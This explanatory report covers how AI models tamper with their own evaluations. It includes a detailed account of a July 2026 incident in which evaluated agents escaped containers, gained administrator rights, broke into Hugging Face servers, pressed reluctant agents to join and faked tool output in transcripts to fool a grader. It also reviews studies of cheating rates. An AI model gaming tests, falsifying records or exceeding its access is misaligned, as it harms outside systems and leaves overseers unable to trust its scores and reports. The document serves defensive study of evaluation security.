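# Protecting AI evaluations from tampering by the models being tested

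## What an evaluation pipeline is and how a tested model can reach it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, a grading procedure decides which ones it passed, and the score is the share it passed. Companies use these scores to choose which model to deploy. Developers, governments and independent testers use them to judge whether a model has abilities dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that run in a loop and can use tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task. Those tools sometimes give the agent access to more than the task requires, so it may be able to read the answers, change the program that grades it or alter the record of its own actions. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) calls this adversarial measurement, because the agent being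 measured can interfere with the instrument measuring it.

In the 2010s, researchers knew the problem mainly from theory and toy systems. They called it reward hacking when a system got a high score without doing the intended task, and reward tampering when it altered the mechanism that computes the score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early example, a boat-racing game agent that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the course. Testers now see such behaviour in frontier models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model the institute checked for cheating attempted it.

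### From task file to published score

Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, has a typical layout. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has four parts: a written instruction, a container (a packaged software environment with its own files), a set of tests and a reference solution. The agent should see the instruction and the inside of the container, but not the tests or the solution.

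An evaluator first fetches the tasks, often from Hugging Face, a public platform that hosts models and datasets. The evaluator then runs a harness, the software that gives the agent its task and tools and records what it does. AISI's *Tutorial* for one harness, Inspect, includes a small agent evaluation in which the model has three attempts and 30 messages to find a hidden string called a flag. The model works with a shell and Python in a Linux sandbox, a restricted computer environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems.

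Sandboxes usually allow some connections to the outside, because the harness must send requests to the model, which often runs on its provider's servers, and many tasks need software packages. Even in tasks for which OpenAI had switched off internet access, its agents could fetch packages from an internal service called Artifactory, which was itself connected to the internet. Houlamy and colleagues add that a model provider's interface may also offer file storage and web search, so an evaluator who means to let the agent contact only the model may be giving it access to those services too.

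Grading begins when the agent stops. According to *MetaPI* (2026), the Terminal-Bench harness copies the tests into the container only at this point, so the agent cannot read them while it works. But the tests then run in a container that the agent has been free to modify. *Meta-Task* (2026) says that in tasks with this layout, a script finishes the grading by running the tests and writing a 1 or a 0 to a file. That digit is the result of the whole task, and it can be trusted only if the agent could not have written it.

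Other designs move the grader out of the agent's environment. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a robotics benchmark, keeps the grading code in a separate container that the agent cannot see. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) runs the grader outside the sandbox, where it reads submissions from a single folder and recomputes the expected outputs from hidden data. For questions without an exact answer, a model often does the grading. Inspect's ready-made model grader has the model under test grade its own answers unless the evaluator names another model.

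Throughout the run, the harness records the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs in a transcript. Transcripts and scores go into a results store. The evaluator then adds up the passes, and the pass rate appears in the model's release documents or on a public leaderboard.

| Component | Who should control it | What the tested model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Benchmark author | Read them |
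| Hidden answers and tests | Benchmark author, then the grader | Nothing |
| Sandbox | Evaluator | Edit files and run programs inside it |
| Package and network services | Evaluator | Fetch what the task needs |
| Grader | Evaluator | Hand in work through one fixed channel |
| Transcript | Evaluator's harness | Nothing; the harness does the recording |
| Results store | Evaluator | Nothing |
| Hosting platform | Platform operator, with checks by the evaluator | Nothing during the run |

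The trust boundary, the line between what the tested model may control and what the evaluator must control, runs between the last two columns.

### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system and how. Here the adversary is the tested model, along with any code it runs and any copies of it running at the same time.

Graders often have to run a program that the agent wrote, and Houlamy and colleagues point out that the agent can keep acting through that program after it has stopped work. They also assume that the agent may know everything about the grading except the hidden test data and the random numbers used to generate inputs, since a benchmark's published material can turn up in training data. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar adversary that can issue any command, edit files, adapt to feedback and exploit mistakes in how a task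 was packaged.

Zheng and colleagues trust the evaluation host, its operating system and the container software. Houlamy and colleagues trust the isolation mechanism, the benchmark's authors and the grading code they write. They don't trust the way benchmarks run that code, which is often in an environment the agent has modified. They acknowledge that agents have escaped containers and found new bugs in virtual machines, and assume that defenders will patch such bugs. That assumption is least reliable for the models that are best at hacking, whose evaluations matter most for security.

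The threat model should include copies of the tested model because evaluators run many attempts in parallel, often on shared services. Copies that can share what they learn may defeat a safeguard that would stop any one of them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that the company meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared package service.

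A model can do any of this in pursuit of a score, without wanting to deceive people. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) takes a similar view in the *Background* to its review of its own evaluation logs, which says that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. Thaman tested 13 models and found that the written reasoning in 72% of reward-hacking episodes gave an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. One model invented its performance figures and explained this as a way to submit something valid in the time available. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, even the agents that falsified parts of their transcripts in July 2026 reasoned about fooling an automated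 scorer, not humans, though a person who later relies on such a transcript is still misled.

### Looking up answers, tampering, weak tests and underperformance

"Reward hacking" and "cheating" cover several behaviours, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them into one rate. Studies also categorise these behaviours differently. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's summary of the CAISI review, uses two categories, improper access to solutions and gaming the grader. *RH-Detect* (2026) groups editing the tests with hard-coding the answers, but puts patching the program that runs the tests in another category. Percentages from different studies may therefore count quite different acts.

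**Looking up answers** doesn't change the pipeline. The agent submits a solution it found, and the grader correctly reports a match. CAISI found two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, retrieving online walkthroughs for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Successes of this kind made up at least 0.3% of the logs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that instead read the expected answers from earlier evaluation outputs left in their workspace. Their developers noticed because the agents passed a case that no honest agent could pass.

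**Tampering** is reward hacking that alters or subverts part of the pipeline. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real bugs in open-source software, CAISI saw several models edit the tests. The edits didn't improve their scores because the scoring system restores the tests before grading. Evaluators therefore need to count attempts and successes separately.

**Satisfying a weak test** means meeting the grader's condition without doing what the task's author intended. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit a particular known vulnerability, but for some tasks the grader checks only whether the target server has stopped responding. Models overwhelmed the server with traffic, and the grader, working as written, passed them. At least 4.8% of CAISI's logs on its internal version of the benchmark were passes of this general kind, in which the model produced the required effect without exploiting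 the intended vulnerability.

Tampering can be hard to distinguish from passing a weak test. OpenAI's o4-mini passed one SWE-bench task by disabling a check inside the code it was supposed to repair. Houlamy and colleagues classify this as tampering with acceptance checks, while CAISI classifies it as overfitting to the tests. CAISI's reading fits the trust boundary better, because the agent was allowed to change that code and better tests would have caught the fault.

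The distinction matters because a safeguard against one behaviour may not stop another. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran scripted attacks on three machine-learning tasks, with 120 episodes for each combination of model and safeguard. With no safeguards, the attacks altered the evaluator and reached held-out data in every episode. Scoring with a protected copy of the evaluator stopped all the tampering but none of the leakage. Blocking access to the held-out data during training did the opposite, and only the two safeguards together stopped both. The models were small, but the attacks were scripted, so the result depends little on the models' skill.

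**Deliberate underperformance**, or sandbagging, is a different problem from tampering. A model that chooses to fail a task it can do need not cross any boundary in the pipeline. The answers stay secret, the grader works correctly, and the transcript and low score accurately record the model's poor work. AISI has found that models can sometimes do this when prompted to, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of the institute's work by the law firm CMS. Securing the pipeline does not help, because the evaluator needs a way to draw out the model's full ability. A model is tampering if it lowers its score by changing the grader or the results.

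### What a pipeline has to protect

The first property is that the answers stay secret. CAISI's Cybench evaluation failed to ensure this when someone accidentally left a solution string in a task's configuration file and agents opened the file.

The grader needs integrity, meaning that only the evaluator's own procedure determines what passes. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from tests by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in which a model replaced the evaluation program with one that accepted every submission. Zheng and colleagues point out that a sound grader is still not enough if the agent can influence what reaches it, and they divide the requirements more finely, into seven integrity conditions.

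Evaluation records have to be both accurate and complete. In July 2026, roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsified entries, all small in scale. Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. Zheng and colleagues note that a transcript alone omits events on the host machine, such as how the system assembled the grader's inputs.

Containment means that the agent stays within the systems the evaluator assigned to it. It failed in the same July incident, when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and into Hugging Face's servers. At AISI, a model was given a task that a configuration error had made impossible. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. Loss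 of containment is especially serious because an escaped agent may be able to reach the answers, the grader and the records.

### What false passes do to a result

Suppose a model taking a 100-task evaluation solves 30 tasks, passes another 12 by tampering and fails the other 58. The published score is 42%, but more than a quarter of the passes are false, and the usual error bar doesn't account for them. For 42 passes in 100 tasks, the 95% margin is about 10 points either way (1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100) ≈ 0.097), so the range runs from 32% to 52% and excludes the true figure of 30%. If the evaluation had more tasks and the rate of tampering stayed the same, the range would narrow around the false score of 42%.

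The 12 false passes also do not show how many of the benchmark's tasks a model could cheat on. Zheng and colleagues distinguish exposure, where a task offers a way to cheat, from use, where a model cheats that way in a particular run. If 40 of the 100 tasks offered a way to cheat, the next model might use all 40.

Even if reviewers catch all 12 false passes, they can't tell how many of the tasks the model can solve, because it might have been able to solve the ones it tampered with. Counting those 12 tasks as failures gives a score of 30%, and excluding them gives 30 of 88, or 34%.

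METR (2026) ran into this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

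METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based its view of the model's abilities instead on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Release decisions often depend on whether a result meets a threshold. If a buyer in the invented case requires 40%, the model qualifies because it gets credit for 12 tasks it never did, and it outscores a rival that honestly solved 36. CAISI also notes that loopholes unfairly penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

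Tampering can also hide a dangerous ability. Suppose the 40% line is now the point at which a developer must add safeguards, and the model could have solved 11 of the 12 tasks honestly but found tampering easier. Its honest score would then have been 41%. If reviewers mark the false passes as failures, they will report 30%, and the developer will not add the safeguards. When METR discarded such attempts instead, it was left with no data on several of its informative long tasks, the kind that would reveal an advanced ability. An agent that can write to the results could also record failures, although most of the attacks that Houlamy and colleagues catalogue are meant to gain unearned passes.

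Tampering may itself demonstrate an ability that the evaluator should know about. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which by the company's account did not raise their evaluation score. Someone who saw only that score would not have learned that the agents could carry out such a break-in.

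## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation

The break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, on several models in July 2026. Each task names a known vulnerability in real software, and the agent has to turn it into a working attack on a copy of that software in a separate container. A successful attack lets the agent read a flag, which it submits as proof. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for work with other agents, and did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

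Two long accounts appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is the independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR and the third at the research group Redwood Research. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve. They also seem to differ on whether the agents falsified records that OpenAI relies on.

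### A message board in the package service

The agents first improvised a way to communicate two months before the attack, during training. On May 8, a training task required an agent to use files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the internal service that supplied software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. According to OpenAI, the company had given the agents a shared login that let them write to the service, so they didn't have to hack anything to leave notes.

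By May 26, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and the next day a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

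The agents kept their administrator access for another week. Their traffic brought Artifactory down late on July 4. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised account and programs that the agents had installed. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt copy on July 6, which incidentally erased the message board. OpenAI says the leaders handling this incident did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. Yet the responders to the June 27 alert had identified the board eight days earlier.

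The repairs closed the route to administrator rights and removed the shared login. But large numbers of agents still used a single internet-connected service, which had made both the message board and the internet access possible.

### From the restart to the disclosure

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7 with tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed begin at about 21:00 UTC. Shortly after midnight, agents regained internet access. The following night, one agent could not solve a task and started a message board to ask for help. It became the main board, and three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages there.

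On July 9, agents escaped from their containers into the surrounding virtual machine. They also took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using for CyberGym, a related benchmark. The sandbox gave them a more convenient base on the internet. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

Agents began compromising Hugging Face itself early on July 11, when one uploaded a dataset that caused a company server to disclose confidential data, including credentials. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a server. By July 13, agents had run code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face then locked them out. Most had already stopped when a large group ended simultaneously at about 01:30 on July 12,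 for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

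OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a research cluster. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation, which linked the two companies' cases. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21.

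Hugging Face released a technical timeline a week later. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities.

### What the agents reached in the pipeline

The table sorts the agents' targets by component, and combines the findings of OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues.

| Component | What the agents attempted | How far they got |
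|---|---|---|
| Answers and flags | Get flags without solving the tasks | Found a general way to produce valid flags within hours |
| Grader | Learn how it worked, then fool or alter it | Saw part of the command that starts it; found no general way past it by July 13 |
| Transcripts | Fake the output of tools and delete earlier evidence | Faked output in at least 96 transcripts; no known deletions |
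| Test target | Substitute an easier version | Replaced a trusted image in a cache, with no evidence that anything ran it; one agent took over its live target on July 19 |
| Package service | Exchange messages, reach the internet, gain control | Did all of these and regained administrator rights after the rebuild |
| Hosting platform | Find private datasets, earlier attempts and clues about the grader | Ran code on 41 servers and copied private evaluation data |

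The behavior in the first row would have been enough to invalidate the score, because agents worked out the flags from public material about the benchmark and OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. They expected a grader to check this by reading their transcripts, and to disqualify them if the flag appeared before a legitimate attack. Most of the later tampering was an attempt to defeat this second check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

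OpenAI says this extra effort did not raise the score, but neither account gives the score or the number of agents that submitted a flag they had not earned. Wijk and colleagues did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so the effect on the result remains unknown.

Some agents studied the grader by leaving programs running that would report to the board after the agents had submitted their work. This could make an agent fail its own task and did not benefit that agent. Other agents recruited volunteers whose budgets were nearly exhausted, and sometimes pressed reluctant ones to go ahead. Houlamy and colleagues warn that an agent can act through its code after it has stopped work. That was the case here, and other agents were still running and could use what the code reported.

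Agents tried to take control of the test target through Artifactory's cache. A sandbox starts from an image, a packaged copy of a program and the files it needs. From July 9, agents tried to replace a trusted CyberGym image with one they controlled, and OpenAI confirmed that they replaced it in the cache. If OpenAI had then started a target from that image, an agent would have controlled the machine it was supposed to attack. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the replacement image. Wijk and colleagues think the plan may never have been able to work.

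On July 19, an agent took control of its own live target by another route. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents then controlled endpoints that other agents were connecting to. Responders began shutting down the runs 37 minutes later. Any results an agent got from those endpoints in the meantime would be suspect, even if that agent was working honestly.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with public models or datasets. This matters to other evaluators because many of them download their tasks from the site.

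### How the agents faked tool calls

On July 9, an agent told the board that it could insert made-up text into the tool output recorded in its transcript. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had inserted text this way. The early method could only add text to the real output. On July 11, agents found ways to suppress the real output, and then to run a different command from the one recorded in the transcript. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears in the transcript with the output "SPOOFTEST".

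Agents hoped to use this to stage a convincing attack on the target, in which they would appear to run a legitimate exploit and get the flag back. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests that were easy to spot, and no case in which an agent used the method to deceive a grader on a large scale. The steps that set up the method also remained visible in the transcript. The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, and in the "SPOOFTEST" case the agent remarked that the deception had worked.

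Faking future output did not help an agent whose transcript already showed an illegitimately obtained flag. Many agents tried to remove such evidence by editing log files inside their containers, though they usually acknowledged that a grader would probably use some other record. Some tried to trigger a container reset, which would have erased recent activity from the transcript. Wijk and colleagues found no successful attempt by July 13. A successful reset might have erased the evidence that it happened, but the agents' long record of failed attempts makes an undetected success unlikely.

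### How outside investigators reconstructed the incident

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits, though they had originally planned a single two-day visit. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and had about 285 by the second visit. OpenAI later found that these covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some of these overlapped with the earlier set, so the total was about 1,300. The investigators did not discover that agents had successfully faked tool calls until they had this larger set.

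Their other main source was a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of about 6,000 files, and another 63,000 or so were separate messages. To see how much was missing from the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but those transcripts had gaps and covered slightly over 90% of the activity.

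About 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

The automated search found faked tool calls in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. The true share in this group is probably higher, because the search missed some cases, including one that the investigators knew about from other evidence. The 7% figure also can't be generalized to the tens of thousands of agents in the whole evaluation, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts for their connection with the board or the attack, and the technique spread on the board.

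The greatest weakness of the investigation is its dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too much for the three investigators to read. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts, label behaviour and write summaries, more than a thousand pages in all. They spot-checked this work and found errors, some of which had gone unnoticed for some time. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

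GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected any. Findings that depend on its judgement, such as those about the agents' motives, therefore deserve less confidence than findings a person can check directly, such as a visibly false output. Hugging Face had used a different model, the open-weight GLM-5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 events from its side of the attack, because commercial models' safety filters had blocked the work. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

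The investigation also stopped at July 13, before the agents took over OpenAI's research cluster. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had held administrator rights over the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they could not rule it out. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

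### Stealing answers or studying the grader

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim in attacking Hugging Face was to understand the grader. By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. They thought they still needed a way to satisfy the check on how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had first said, on July 21, that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions from its production database. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

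To test this reading, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, allowing several motives per agent. It classified 97 agents as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 were classified as having both motives. When it had to choose a primary motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

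These percentages are rough. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution or show what a grader accepts. What the agents took does not show which motive they had either, because private CyberGym data could have served both purposes.

OpenAI's later explanation is closer to this view. In its August post, OpenAI still names the search for solutions as a primary driver, but acknowledges that many agents continued to attack Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because of what they expected the grader to check. The search for solutions cannot explain those agents' behaviour, though it may explain that of others. Better protection of the answers would therefore have removed only part of the incentive to attack.

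### Whether the faked entries reached OpenAI's own logs

The second disagreement is about whether agents altered the records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues report that the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained tool outputs that agents had altered.

Both statements could be true if they concern different logs. A separate mechanism recorded the transcripts, so when agents edited the log files inside the containers, the transcripts did not change. If OpenAI was referring to those edits, the accounts agree. Faked tool calls did put false entries in the transcripts, because the agents changed what a command returned and the recording mechanism then stored the false output. A log that exposes later alterations would not have caught this, because the entries were already false when they were recorded.

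It is less clear what OpenAI's graders and monitors read. The grader in this evaluation checked only the flag. OpenAI also had monitors that scan a model's written reasoning and actions, but it says they did not run on these evaluations. This means no grader or monitor was reading transcripts that the agents could have corrupted. OpenAI's statement would be correct for these runs, but it would offer little reassurance about an evaluation in which a model does read the transcript.

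OpenAI has since applied its monitors to past runs. If the monitors read the kind of transcript that Wijk and colleagues received, they could have encountered the false outputs too, and the two accounts would conflict. Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader checking the agents' methods would have used such transcripts. OpenAI's report does not specify which logs it refers to, and it does not address the 96 altered transcripts, although the company had reviewed drafts of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the 96 transcripts with the logs its monitors use.

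### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These 198 were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was, on average, about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700 ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

A task that no model has solved may be either hard or impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended vulnerability. The creators included these programs unintentionally, because it is often difficult to determine whether a bug allows an attack. The agent that started the main board posted its first message there after concluding that its bug could never reveal the flag.

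The creators' estimate implies roughly 270 to 360 impossible tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have passed some impossible tasks in unintended ways, which a grader that checks only the flag would not detect. If they did, more than 198 tasks had no honest solution.

Wijk and colleagues describe how an impossible task could lead an agent to the board. When the intended vulnerability fails, a natural next step is to look for other versions of the software or for published instructions. The package service was the obvious place to start, and an agent exploring it could see traces of other agents' work. OpenAI found that participation in the board also rose when it allowed agents more reasoning. Difficult tasks use up more reasoning, so these figures can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of more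 time. However, the episodes in May suggest that impossibility played a role, because they also began when an agent lacked a file it needed, even though the work was quite different.

Developers can't simply delete impossible tasks, because they may not know which ones are impossible, and the hardest solvable tasks are the most informative about an advanced model. To give models an acceptable alternative to completing a task, OpenAI says it is expanding its use of training graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

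### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and it soon removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. It also shut down the research model and locked away its weights. In its longer-term plan, OpenAI assumes that agents will sometimes defeat an individual safeguard. The plan requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate network restrictions on the sandbox and on the cluster that hosts it. It also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the live internet, even indirectly through another service, which Artifactory had made possible.

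OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning and actions in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of exactly this behaviour, so this claim does not establish how well they would detect an unfamiliar form of tampering.

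The failure was also partly one of response, since people at OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May and on June 27, and the evaluations continued. The new incident-response rules address this more directly. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 run should have been paused under this rule if its alert had counted as severe, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also defining who may stop a run and who must approve its restart. It is building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type at once, and eventually to stop runs automatically when nobody responds.

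### How far one incident generalises

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Some evidence supports this description. On July 28, OpenAI said its review so far had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the board, and the company's later tests suggest that its production system prompts make such break-ins much less likely.

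An attack on this scale may be rare, but the conditions for it were present in OpenAI's ordinary research. Agents built message boards in May and again within two days of the July 6 rebuild, and they gained administrator rights over Artifactory on June 26 and July 13. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained those rights using material that earlier agents had left in the cache. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe infrastructure became more frequent over part of the research model's training, which had sometimes rewarded them. The company had deliberately trained the model to persist and to collaborate, and the benchmark's creators had warned that many tasks might be impossible.

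The incident shows that agents in a real evaluation can obtain the flags, falsify entries in their transcripts and take control of outside systems without a human directing them to. It cannot show how often agents behave this way. It also cannot show how much each condition contributed, because OpenAI has not published a matching run with only solvable tasks, or one in which the agents could not communicate.

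## How often models interfere with their tests: log reviews and controlled experiments

Evaluators have used two methods to estimate how often models interfere with their tests. Some have searched the transcripts of evaluations they had already run. Others have run experiments in which they changed the prompt, the safeguards or the model and counted how often interference occurred. The estimates range from a fraction of one percent to more than a third, even for the same benchmark.

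### CAISI's search of its own transcripts

CAISI published its log review in November 2025. CAISI had far too many transcripts for people to read, and it notes that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. If 0.3% of transcripts contain a successful cheat, someone who reads 100 at random has a 74% chance of finding none (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

Language models therefore did most of the reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a panel of three reviewer models. Each received the transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric that listed known ways to cheat on that benchmark, plus an "other" category for new ones. The reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. These checks remove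 false alarms but can't recover cases the models missed, so the published rates are lower bounds.

CAISI labelled improper access to answers "solution contamination" and gaming of the scoring system "grader gaming". Hamin and Edelman give the rates for each:

| Benchmark | Category | Models that succeeded | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | GPT-5, o3 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | o3 | 0.1% |
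| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | o4-mini | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Grader gaming | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o | 4.8% |

These percentages combine results from models and tasks that differed widely. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had 2,490 runs, one by each of five models on each of 498 tasks. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, so its rate was 1%, compared with 0.2% for the five models together. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them, so the 4.8% rate partly reflects how many of the tasks were flawed.

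Failed attempts were much more common than successes. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so on most of their attempts, but CAISI found no successful guesses. On CVE-Bench, some agents weakened a local copy of the target software, which had no effect on the server they were supposed to attack. The table doesn't include these failed attempts, although they may indicate what a more capable model will try.

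### Later findings from METR and AISI

Rates also varied widely by task type in METR's early results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's 2025 finding that frontier models hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite but in over 30% on research engineering tasks.

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated on its standard harness. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. On another, it obtained hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect these rates.

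AISI's July 2026 figures cover five models, each run 475 times on its cyber evaluations. AISI counts any attempt to reach the goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the attempt works. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) lists the rates: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The margin of sampling error is about 3 percentage points for the highest rate and 2.5 for the lowest. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be.

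AISI used a language model to find these cases and tested it against examples that people had identified. AISI regards the rates as lower bounds. For its published capability results, it also reviews transcripts by hand, and to its knowledge no model has cheated in those results without being caught. This is reassuring about the kinds of cheating its reviewers can recognise, but AISI could say the same if some cheating had gone undetected.

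Checks that took less effort worked poorly. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about the cheating. Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes as it works, and it rarely wrote any for the action that AISI classified as cheating.

In AISI's tests, cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, and the institute attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. In an earlier study, from 2025, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models deliberately impossible versions of coding benchmarks, and CAISI reports that the more capable models generally cheated more. However, those tasks could not be passed honestly, so a model's skill at honest work could not lower its cheating rate.

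### Dreadnode's experiment with three prompts

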